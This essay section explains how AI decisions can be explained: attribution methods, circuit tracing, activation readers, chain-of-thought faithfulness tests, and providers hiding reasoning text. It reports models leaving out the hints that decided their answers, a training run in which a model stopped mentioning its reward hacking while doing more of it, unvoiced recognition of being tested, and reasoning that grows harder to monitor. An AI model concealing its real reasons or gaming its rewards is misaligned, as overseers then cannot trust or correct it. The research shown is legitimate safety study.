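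Suppose a fraud score depends on two factors: A, several recent refunds, and B, a new delivery address. The score is 0.10 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.60 with both. The effect of A depends on when one adds it. Added first, it raises the score by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30. Added after B, it raises the score by 0.40, from 0.20 to 0.60. The Shapley value is the average over all the orders in which one could add the factors:

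$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ factors, $S$ is any group of factors that leaves out factor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the factors in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$. With two factors there are two orders, so each counts for half:

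$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(0.30-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.60-0.20) = 0.30$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12(0.20-0.10) + \tfrac12(0.60-0.30) = 0.20$$

The two values add up to 0.50, which is exactly the difference between the score the model outputs with both factors and the score it outputs with neither. The method also gives equal values to factors that have equal effects on the score, and zero to a factor that never changes it.

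The attribution establishes much less about the mechanism. A network might produce these four scores by adding a penalty when both factors occur together, by looking them up in a table, or by using an internal concept such as "organised fraud" that nobody has noticed. All three would give A 0.30 and B 0.20. The customer could also easily misunderstand the result. If told that the refunds contributed 0.30, the customer might expect the score to fall to 0.30 without them, but it would fall to 0.20.

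Twenty factors have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them. Somebody must also decide what "without A" means. For a customer with several refunds, it could mean no refunds or the number an average customer has, and the two choices can produce different explanations of the same score.

Other attribution methods divide the same score differently. One simple method adds each factor alone to a case with neither factor, and another removes each factor alone from the case with both.

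| Method | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each factor to a case with neither | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Remove each factor from the full case | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

All three methods rank A higher here, but with three factors their rankings can differ. Suppose A always adds 0.30, while B and C add 0.50, but only when both are present. Adding each factor on its own gives A 0.30 and the other two nothing. Removing each factor on its own from the full set gives B and C 0.50 each and puts A last with 0.30. Shapley values put A first again, with 0.30 against 0.25 each for B and C. All three calculations are correct, but they measure slightly different things. A company that may choose its method after seeing the results can therefore choose, to some extent, which reason to give the customer.

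### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to find the steps inside the network. Anthropic published the best-known examples in March 2025, in which Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

The method deals with superposition by training a second model, in which 30 million units called features replace the layers that contain the neurons. Only a few features are active at any time. Many correspond to something a person can name, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", and the researchers choose the names by looking at the texts that activate each feature. For a given prompt, they calculate which features influenced which others, drop the weak connections, group similar features by hand and draw what remains as a diagram. Where the second model doesn't match the original, they add an error term that nobody can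 interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining them.

For the prompt `36+59=`, the diagram showed parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together, the two results give 95.

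The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The diagram for this longer exchange showed the same features as before and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues say the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while the paths that do the adding developed separately. One sum is not enough to judge models' written reasoning in general, which researchers have tested far more widely.

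The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed activations in the original model while it ran. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The path for the size of the answer was still mostly intact, and 8 is the last digit of 9 plus 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the diagram does not capture everything.

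The same features were active in texts that contain no explicit sums. In one, the model had to supply the year of an article in volume 36 of a journal that first appeared in 1960, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with the one for 9 plus 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998. That result would be hard to explain if the feature had nothing to do with addition.

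A medical example is closer to the decisions that services make about people. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should check. The model suggested visual disturbances. Inside the model, the researchers found features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. When they suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a symptom of the rival diagnosis. The diagram was less satisfying for a less clear-cut case, a man with mild breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, and features for acute heart disease contributed to that answer, but the symptoms in the prompt were only weakly connected to those features.

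These results come from prompts where the method gave satisfying insight, which Lindsey and colleagues estimate was about a quarter of those they tried. Even for these prompts, the method revealed only a small part of what the model did. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, adds that understanding a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The refund agent's context might be thousands of words long, and the agent goes through it five times.

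### What researchers could read in 2026

Tools from 2026 need less of this manual work, and some produce sentences instead of diagrams. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model as a pair. The first describes a set of activations in words, and the second uses only that description to reconstruct them. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a good description has to preserve much of the information in the activations.

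This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main examples with other methods. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, before its release. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested. Its written output did not mention this, so someone reading only the output could not have known.

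The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, lists concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It averages Jacobians over many positions in a text. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change with a slight change to each input number. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. They ask readers to treat this as preliminary. Many people took the original paper to claim that Claude is conscious, when it only drew an analogy with one theory of conscious thought, according to *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (Bergmann, 2026).

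All this concerns single moments in a model's work, but an investigation Anthropic published in September 2026 shows what the tools can do with a long task. In several security exercises, Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during runs of 10 to 34 hours. In one run, which contained 1,881 actions, the model's reasoning text kept describing those systems as simulated. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether the text matched the model's internal state.

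In that run, the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning text for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the language autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compares an activation with the average activation before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and at 8.2% in a matched comparison. Both results are consistent with the model being less certain internally than its reasoning text suggested.

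The internal evidence also fits less interesting explanations. The autoencoder's descriptions are sometimes made up, and the second tool scores only single words. When the researchers asked the model whether its actions were harmless, the autoencoder described a few of the model's answers as justifications for carrying on. But those answers did argue for carrying on, so the tool may only have described the text. Anthropic called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own. Its researchers put more trust in the written reasoning and the answers to follow-up questions, mainly because they had more experience interpreting them. Specialists with full access to the model got a weak hint about one question, whether the model registered that the systems were real. Explaining each of the 1,881 actions would take far more work.

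*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines a much smaller problem more closely. The researchers gave an agent a list of the actions available on a live web page, but 32.6% of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list. For example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is small and old by current standards, but its weights are public, so the researchers could inspect everything.

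A simple statistical test on the activations could predict the mistake quite well before the agent had written a word. It scored an invented action higher than a valid one in about 80% of random pairs. Pushing the activations in the opposite direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. That may be enough for a company that only wants fewer mistakes.

The correction did not explain the mistakes, however. It lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions, so the researchers had probably found something specific to that format rather than a general cause. They also strengthened some parts of the network and weakened others to find which were responsible. The best combination fixed only 8.9% of the mistakes. Choosing which parts to strengthen by the effect of disturbing them fixed 4.5%, and choosing them by how differently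 they behaved in good and bad cases fixed 6.3%. Here too, different methods of assigning responsibility gave different results, and neither found a main source of the mistakes.

The researchers had similar trouble with the input. Disturbing the list of actions had a large effect but did not show what in a particular list led the agent to invent an action. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before and could recover it from its own history when the list was unreadable.

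Aghzal and colleagues argue that long tasks break an assumption behind most of these methods. To find out what caused an output, a researcher compares two runs that differ in one respect, as with the sums, but an agent's context changes after every action. When the team removed from the list the valid action that the agent had chosen, the agent invented one in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then diverged, so that after one step they were no longer comparable.

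These tools all need the model's activations, and a shop that rents a model over a network normally receives only text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their autoencoders for some popular open models, so a shop that runs one of those models could try them. It would still learn nothing about the fraud score, which another company's model produced.

### Whether decisions will become readable

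One reason for optimism is how quickly the tools have improved. In early 2025, researchers needed hours to understand part of how a model processed a short prompt. A year later, they had tools that described a leading model's activations in plain English. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, identifies human labour as the main bottleneck and expects AI to remove it by proposing and testing explanations for millions of features. It says this is probably the only way to make the largest models completely transparent. Some early evidence supports the idea. In an automated test, AI agents looking for what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model did better with the language autoencoders than without them.

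An interpreting model is itself a neural network, so its explanations may be wrong for reasons that nobody can see. This is a serious problem if people have to take the explanations on trust, but researchers can sometimes test them, and the test works regardless of where the hypothesis came from. If an interpreting model identified an old payment dispute as the cause of a high fraud score, a researcher could suppress the part of the activations that represents the dispute, as Lindsey and colleagues did with pre-eclampsia, and check whether the score fell.

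Two leading research groups have nevertheless moved away from the goal of a complete explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. This is weak evidence that a complete explanation is impossible, because Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. One of them is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which also means that there is more to explain inside the model even as the tools improve.

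Müller uses the term "deep opacity" to mean that nobody can know everything a set of data might reveal, because someone may later invent a new method of analysis or combine the data with another set. He points to databases that seemed safe to publish until somebody found a way to identify the people in them. He classes the black box of a neural network separately, as standard opacity. Deep opacity does look permanent, but it does not prevent anyone from explaining a score. The fraud-scoring company might one day be able to explain exactly how it arrived at 0.81 and still be unable to tell the customer what else anyone could infer from their order history.

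A better argument for permanent opacity is that a faithful explanation may be too large for a person to read. The most consistent finding of Lindsey and colleagues was that the models are very complex, even on simple prompts. They suspect that only an overwhelmingly large diagram could describe the mechanisms faithfully. If so, even with perfect tools, somebody would have to decide what to leave out to make the explanation readable. That choice would raise the same difficulty as the choice between attribution methods. The size of a faithful explanation is also one argument for using simpler models when the stakes are high.

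How much this matters depends on what people need to know, and a customer rarely needs the whole calculation. A good enough tool might show whether the disputed payment pushed the score above the shop's limit of 0.75, without explaining the rest of the network. Progress on narrow questions like this seems likely, at least for single outputs. A full, readable account of a long agent run seems much less likely, and nothing published by December 2026 comes close to one.

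Even a perfect account of the causes might not satisfy the customer. Müller observes that people who ask why a system rejected them usually want a justification as well as a cause. Suppose a future tool proved that the score was high because a previous tenant had disputed a card payment three years earlier. The customer would still ask why a stranger's dispute should count against them. No tool could find that answer in the activations, so the companies that chose to use the score would have to provide it.

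## Does the reasoning a model writes down show how it decided?

Activations are hard to read, but the reasoning text a model writes before answering is in ordinary language. Anyone with the shop's trace can read that the coat was within the returns period but the fraud score was over the limit. Those lines look like an explanation because they name two considerations and lead from them to a decision.

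Unlike a justification that a clerk writes the morning after a decision, a model's written reasoning can affect the outcome. Each new piece of text depends on everything before it, including what the model has just written, so the sentence about the score was part of the input from which the model computed the refusal.

However, this process doesn't make the model write down everything that influences it. Suppose the shop had let the agent use its own judgment for scores between 0.70 and 0.85, and the summary of earlier messages noted that the customer was once rude to a clerk. The agent refuses the refund and mentions only the score. If it would have paid the refund without the note about rudeness, its reasoning text omits what decided the case. The model may also work out an answer in its activations, then write very little or write a plausible argument for that answer. When Claude said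 it had carried the 1 in a sum it had done another way, its description was plausible but false, though harmless.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason matches what produced the answer. Researchers usually can't observe what produced the answer, so they test faithfulness by changing the input. They ask a question and record the answer, then ask it again with an added cue, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the cue.

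The result is a disclosure rate:

$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches caused by the cue that the text attributes to it}}{\text{all switches caused by the cue}}.$$

Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some switches to the suggested answer would have happened without the cue. Suppose a model switches on 40 of 100 questions, and repeated runs without the cue indicate that 4 of those switches were due to chance. The cue then caused about 36. If the model's written reasoning attributes the answer to the cue in 9 cases, the disclosure rate is 9/36, or 25%.

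Turpin and colleagues used cues in this way in 2023 and found that models could write reasoning to justify answers that actually came from superficial features of the prompt, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024). In the same year, Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning text instead of the question. They cut the text short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews these methods. If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes half its reasoning, it probably did not need that half.

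Both methods interfere with the model, which leaves open whether the problem occurs without interference. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used ordinary questions with no planted cues and looked for contradictions. For example, a model might argue that one river is longer than another, then argue the opposite when the question is reversed. At least one of these arguments supports a false answer, and something other than the facts probably led to it. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

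Another approach is to judge an explanation by whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Someone told that the agent refused to refund the coat because of a score of 0.81 would expect a refund at 0.60. If the agent also refuses at 0.60, the explanation was misleading, even if every sentence in it was true.

A cue test detects only the influence that the researchers thought to plant. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports the objection that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other rather than how the model works inside. Results vary with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a disclosure rate from exam questions may be a poor estimate of the rate for refund decisions.

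### The hint experiment of 2025

The best-known cue test is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, from spring 2025. Chen, Benton and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to two of the leading models of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and added six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's suggestion or a visual pattern marking the answer. Others gave information that the model arguably should not have used, such as an answer accompanied by a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning text acknowledged using the hint.

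| Model | Disclosure rate, average over all hints | Disclosure rate, unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

So in most cases where a hint changed the answer, a reader would not have learned this from the written reasoning. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. Both models also left out the hint more often on the harder of the two question sets.

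In another experiment, the researchers trained models on questions where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the grading rewarded that answer. The models learned to use the hint in over 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. One question asked what raises the risk of cancer, and the hint wrongly pointed to fish. The model argued at length that fish raises the risk and did not mention the hint.

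Both models are now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment still matters because it showed that detailed, relevant and fluent reasoning can omit the one fact that determined the answer. But a model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any reasoning, so the experiment could not show what happens when a model needs written reasoning to reach its answer.

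### Training that changes what the model writes

A model can stop writing down its shortcuts if training penalises it for doing so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the reasoning text as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts, or by still taking them but not writing about them.

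Over the course of training, the model mentioned hacking less in its reasoning, while its solutions showed more signs of it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

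If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased by a quarter. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning text had become much less reliable but not useless.

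This was a small run, and the model was not part of any product. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty probably caused the change, rather than training in general.

A similar accident at OpenAI seems to have done less damage. OpenAI found that it had unintentionally graded reasoning text while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. Its analyses showed no clear loss of information in the text, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer at the safety research group Redwood Research wrote in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The two companies' results are compatible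 if the damage depends on how strong the pressure is and what it penalises. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make the text less informative, and still aims not to grade it.

Companies also have a commercial reason to change the text, because long reasoning is slow and expensive. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested models that had been trained to write shorter reasoning. On seven kinds of task, their reasoning mostly became less useful for predicting their answers to related questions. But the models acknowledged biasing cues about as often as the original models did. Where that rate fell, it fell most in the models that had shortened their reasoning most relative to the original, regardless of its final length. Shorter reasoning may therefore still reveal a biasing cue but be a worse guide to how the model would treat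 another customer.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for informative reasoning and found improvements, both in models whose reasoning had deteriorated and in others. Nobody knows yet whether such gains persist after further training or in a model that is actively trying to evade its monitors.

### Tasks that need written working

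The best argument for trusting reasoning text is that models need it to do hard tasks. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They distinguish a model's need to think out loud from its propensity to do so, which training might remove.

The necessity comes from the design of nearly all leading language models, the transformer. To produce one piece of text, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. Within that pass, nothing can go from a later layer back to an earlier one. The only way to feed a late result into another round of calculation is to write it down, because the written piece enters at the bottom of the stack the next time. If the stack has $L$ layers and the model writes $k$ pieces before its answer, the longest chain of dependent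 steps is roughly

$$L\,(k+1).$$

A model that writes nothing is limited to $L$ steps. When a task needs a longer chain of steps, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the text must contain information the model is using. Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do.

The formula alone sets a low minimum for how much a model must write. In theory, a model with 100 layers could complete a chain of 1,000 steps by writing only nine pieces of text. Real models need far more because they use their layers imperfectly and one step of reasoning can take many layers. How much a model has to write therefore depends mostly on how much it can do in a single pass, which researchers have to measure.

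There is good practical evidence that the written reasoning is informative. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models wrote plainly that they were going to cheat, or wrote "transferring money because the website instructed me to". A company would want to see the second statement if its agent had followed malicious instructions on a web page. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* and the accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested this more systematically. Monitors that read the reasoning did better than monitors that saw only actions, and longer reasoning was usually more informative. Most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, transparent in this sense.

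Korbak and colleagues concede that some of the relevant reasoning may stay out of the text even on a hard task. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found such failures in experiments with four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. For example, an agent working out a partial refund on an order with eleven items, two currencies and a discount may need to write down its arithmetic. The arithmetic would be faithful, because the agent depends on it. But choosing between the generous rule and the strict one takes no arithmetic, and the note about the customer's rudeness could influence that choice without appearing in the written reasoning.

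The argument from necessity is also weakest for the decisions that most people encounter. Korbak and colleagues had in mind severe dangers that take long planning, such as a sophisticated cyberattack. Refusing the refund in the coat case took two comparisons, a date with a deadline and a score with a limit. Any current model could make those without writing anything, so the model wrote the text only because it tends to.

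### More work inside the model

The number of tasks that need written working is shrinking. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, an OpenAI study, examined how well models solve problems when they may not write any reasoning. They found that this ability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, then over $N$ pieces

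$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that gave three successive pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model predicted the text better.

A plausible reason for the link is that human writing often gives results without showing the steps. To predict the next number in a financial report, a model has to do the calculation internally, because the report leaves it out. A model that gets better at predicting such text also gets better at calculating without writing out the steps.

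This makes the problem hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is close to what developers mean by progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes better prediction as the main source of models' intelligence and proposes perplexity as a common measure across companies. A company could decide not to grade reasoning text, as Google and OpenAI have, but it is unlikely to make its models worse at prediction on purpose. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the correlation and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

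Wang and colleagues also measured how well models can control what their reasoning text contains when told to. Later training stages, including training on text that other models wrote, can increase this control. A model with a lot of control may not use it to hide anything, but readers have less reason to assume that its reasoning text is a by-product of working on the task. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and nobody knew when it was released because the test did not exist yet. Wang and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect stand-ins for how much a reader can learn from the text, but they conclude that reasoning text will become less useful for oversight as models improve.

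The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their working.

Some design changes would weaken the argument from necessity. A model that runs its layers several times before it writes each piece in effect has a larger $L$ and can take more steps without writing them down. Press reports in September 2026 attributed a technique of this kind to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI disputes the reports, as Mills (2026) notes in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, but acknowledges that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which it says was unintentional. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to report how much their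 models' reasoning reveals.

### What a reader can infer

What a model writes in its reasoning is better evidence of how it decided than what it leaves out. If an agent writes that it will write code to get around a faulty test, a reader has reason to take that seriously, because the final answer would probably not have mentioned it and inventing it would have served no purpose. If the reasoning doesn't mention a suspicious influence, that is much weaker evidence that the influence played no part.

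The old hint experiment gives a rough idea of how much less. Suppose an employee at the shop thinks there is a 20% chance that the note about rudeness led to the refusal, and then finds no mention of it in the reasoning text. If the agent disclosed such influences 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with hints, and never mentioned the note when it had no effect, the chance becomes

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.75}{0.20 \times 0.75 + 0.80 \times 1} \approx 0.16.$$

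Reading the text lowered the employee's suspicion from 20% to 16%. With a disclosure rate of 90%, it would have fallen to about 2%. The lack of a disclosure is therefore reassuring only if somebody has measured the model's disclosure rate on similar cases, and a shop that rents a model will rarely have that measurement.

A factor that appears in the text may not have been decisive either. The agent mentioned the score of 0.81, which was enough for a refusal under the shop's original rule. But where the agent has discretion, the score may be only the easiest to justify of several influences. The employee could learn more by rerunning the case several times without the note, and then with a lower score, to see which change leads to a refund. The reasoning text suggests which factors to test, though it may omit some.

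The reader can be more confident about the intermediate results of a long calculation if the model could not have done it without writing out the steps. Statements about the world need a separate check, even when the text faithfully shows how the model decided. In Anthropic's security exercises, the model wrote that real systems were simulated, which was false whether or not it matched the model's internal state. The shop's employee can check the delivery date against the order record but has nothing to check the fraud score against.

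## What do companies keep from their users, and why?

The shop's employee can use the agent's reasoning text only if the shop has it. A shop that runs its own copy of a model can save all of the text. If it rents a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, it gets a summary at most, because these providers don't share the full text. The shop in turn doesn't show the customer its standing instructions to the agent, the fraud score limit of 0.75 or the name of the model that handled the email. All of this already exists in readable form, unlike the meaning of a model's activations, and whoever has it could share it.

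### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

An agent needs its earlier reasoning when a tool result comes back. The model keeps nothing between calls, so it would otherwise see the order record without its own notes on what it wanted to check. The provider could send the reasoning text to the shop, whose harness would return it with the next request. The actual procedure is close to that, except that the provider encrypts the text first:

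1. The model writes its reasoning text and then a tool call.
2. The provider encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the shop with the call, sometimes adding a summary.
3. The shop's harness runs the call and sends everything back with the result, leaving the encrypted part unchanged.
4. The provider decrypts that part and puts the original reasoning back into the model's context.

The shop may therefore store the complete reasoning behind every refusal without being able to read any of it. An entry in its trace might look like this, with invented content:

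```json
{ "type": "thinking",
  "thinking": "",
  "signature": "Rk9vQ2t1b3Jk..." }
```

The empty field is where a summary would go, and the string below it is the encrypted reasoning.

The providers' developer guides, as they stood in October and November 2026, differ only in the details. OpenAI supplies a summary on request, but may first require the developer's organisation to verify its identity. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, and a separate model writes the summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the encrypted part as a representation of the model's internal reasoning state. Developers who manage the conversation themselves must send it back unchanged.

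| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | Not available | Not available | Not available |
| Summary | On request | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | On request |
| Encrypted reasoning | Sent to customers whose conversations OpenAI does not store | Sent with each block of reasoning | Sent with each block of reasoning |
| Price | Covers the full reasoning | Covers the full reasoning | Covers the full reasoning |

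If the model writes 2,000 pieces of reasoning text and the summary has 150, the shop pays for 2,000 and can read 150.

Anthropic now shows less of its models' reasoning than it used to. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the hint experiment, returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the models omit the summary too unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic explains that this lets the answer start sooner, and recommends it for applications that don't show reasoning to anyone. The same default applies to unattended services, which gain little from the extra speed because nobody is waiting for the answer to start. A developer who never changes the setting may not notice that the reasoning is missing until somebody needs it.

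A summary can also lose things that the reasoning text contained. Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but what is key to a programmer looking for a fault may not be what matters to a customer. Suppose the agent's reasoning mentions the note about rudeness in 25% of the cases where the note decided the outcome, and the summary keeps 80% of those mentions. Someone reading summaries would then see the note in

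$$0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.20,$$

or 20% of those cases.

Sometimes no summary arrives. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a participant reproduced a fault that made three GPT-5 models return empty summaries on the "concise" setting, though the other settings still worked. A programmer would notice this quickly, but a service that runs overnight could log empty summaries for weeks before anyone noticed.

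Some newer Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, describing what they just found and will do next. Anthropic distinguishes these updates from reasoning because the model writes them for the person watching. They help people follow a long task, but they are weaker evidence of how the model decided something than text it wrote to work the problem out.

### Instructions and limits

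In the coat example, the shop's standing instructions contain the one sentence that would have explained the refusal.

The company that deploys an agent may not have written all of its instructions. Businesses that build agents with Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot, fill in a ready-made template. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the full paper by Staufer, Feng and colleagues on the survey of 30 agents, describes the result as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business can fully see what the other contributed.

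Companies can publish the instructions they give a model, as Anthropic began doing for its own chat apps in 2024. But those instructions mostly cover how the model should talk to people. A shop has more to lose by publishing its instructions, because they contain amounts and limits that a fraudster could use.

### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 under a single name, but the product contained several models. A fast model answered most questions, another reasoned at length about harder ones, and software called a router chose between them for each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router based its choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, whether it needed tools, and what the user explicitly asked for, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred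 and how often the answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of each model took over.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model. The same page described the router that chose for them, but Fortune (2025) reported that many users still assumed GPT-5 was one model. Developers complained of worse performance. A user who got a poor answer could not easily tell whether GPT-5 was bad at the task or the router had sent an important question to the fast model.

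Much of the anger came from the sudden loss of older models. OpenAI removed them from each account as soon as the account received GPT-5, with no notice period, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out. Some people had used those models as friends or therapists. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. Because users lost models they liked at the same time, the episode is poor evidence of how people feel about hidden routing alone.

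In September 2025, OpenAI began testing another kind of routing, which could move a conversation to a different model for a single message if it touched on sensitive or emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This helps only users who suspect a switch, because those who haven't noticed one won't ask.

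OpenAI then withdrew part of the original router. From 11 December 2025, ChatGPT gave free users and those on the cheapest subscription GPT-5.2 Instant by default and no longer sent their harder questions to a reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change to cost. The change affected hundreds of millions of people, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These users could now know which model they were getting, but it was the weakest of the new series. In early 2026, only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026).

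When developers rent a model directly, they name it in each request, so no router needs to choose one for them. But current models from all three providers adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the request, and some Claude models skip reasoning when a request looks simple. The GPT-5 router chose between a quick answer and a careful one by switching models, but that choice now often happens inside a single model. The developer can set a general level of effort and see how much reasoning the model did, but the developer's customers can't do either.

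Ready-made business tools may hide more. At the end of 2025, HubSpot's Breeze selected a model automatically from OpenAI's range, while 9 of the 30 agents in the index explicitly let users choose among providers. Automatic selection makes a disputed decision harder to check. If the shop's employee reruns the refund case without the note about rudeness and the tool grants the refund, the reason may be the missing note or a different model.

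### The reasons for secrecy

OpenAI says it restricts reasoning text partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Its service discards a customer's encrypted reasoning if the customer switches to another family of models, a less capable model or another organisation, and OpenAI calls this "one of our safeguards against distillation" in its guide for developers. Reasoning text is useful for distillation because it contains the method as well as the answer, so a rival who collected enough of it could build a similar model for much less money.

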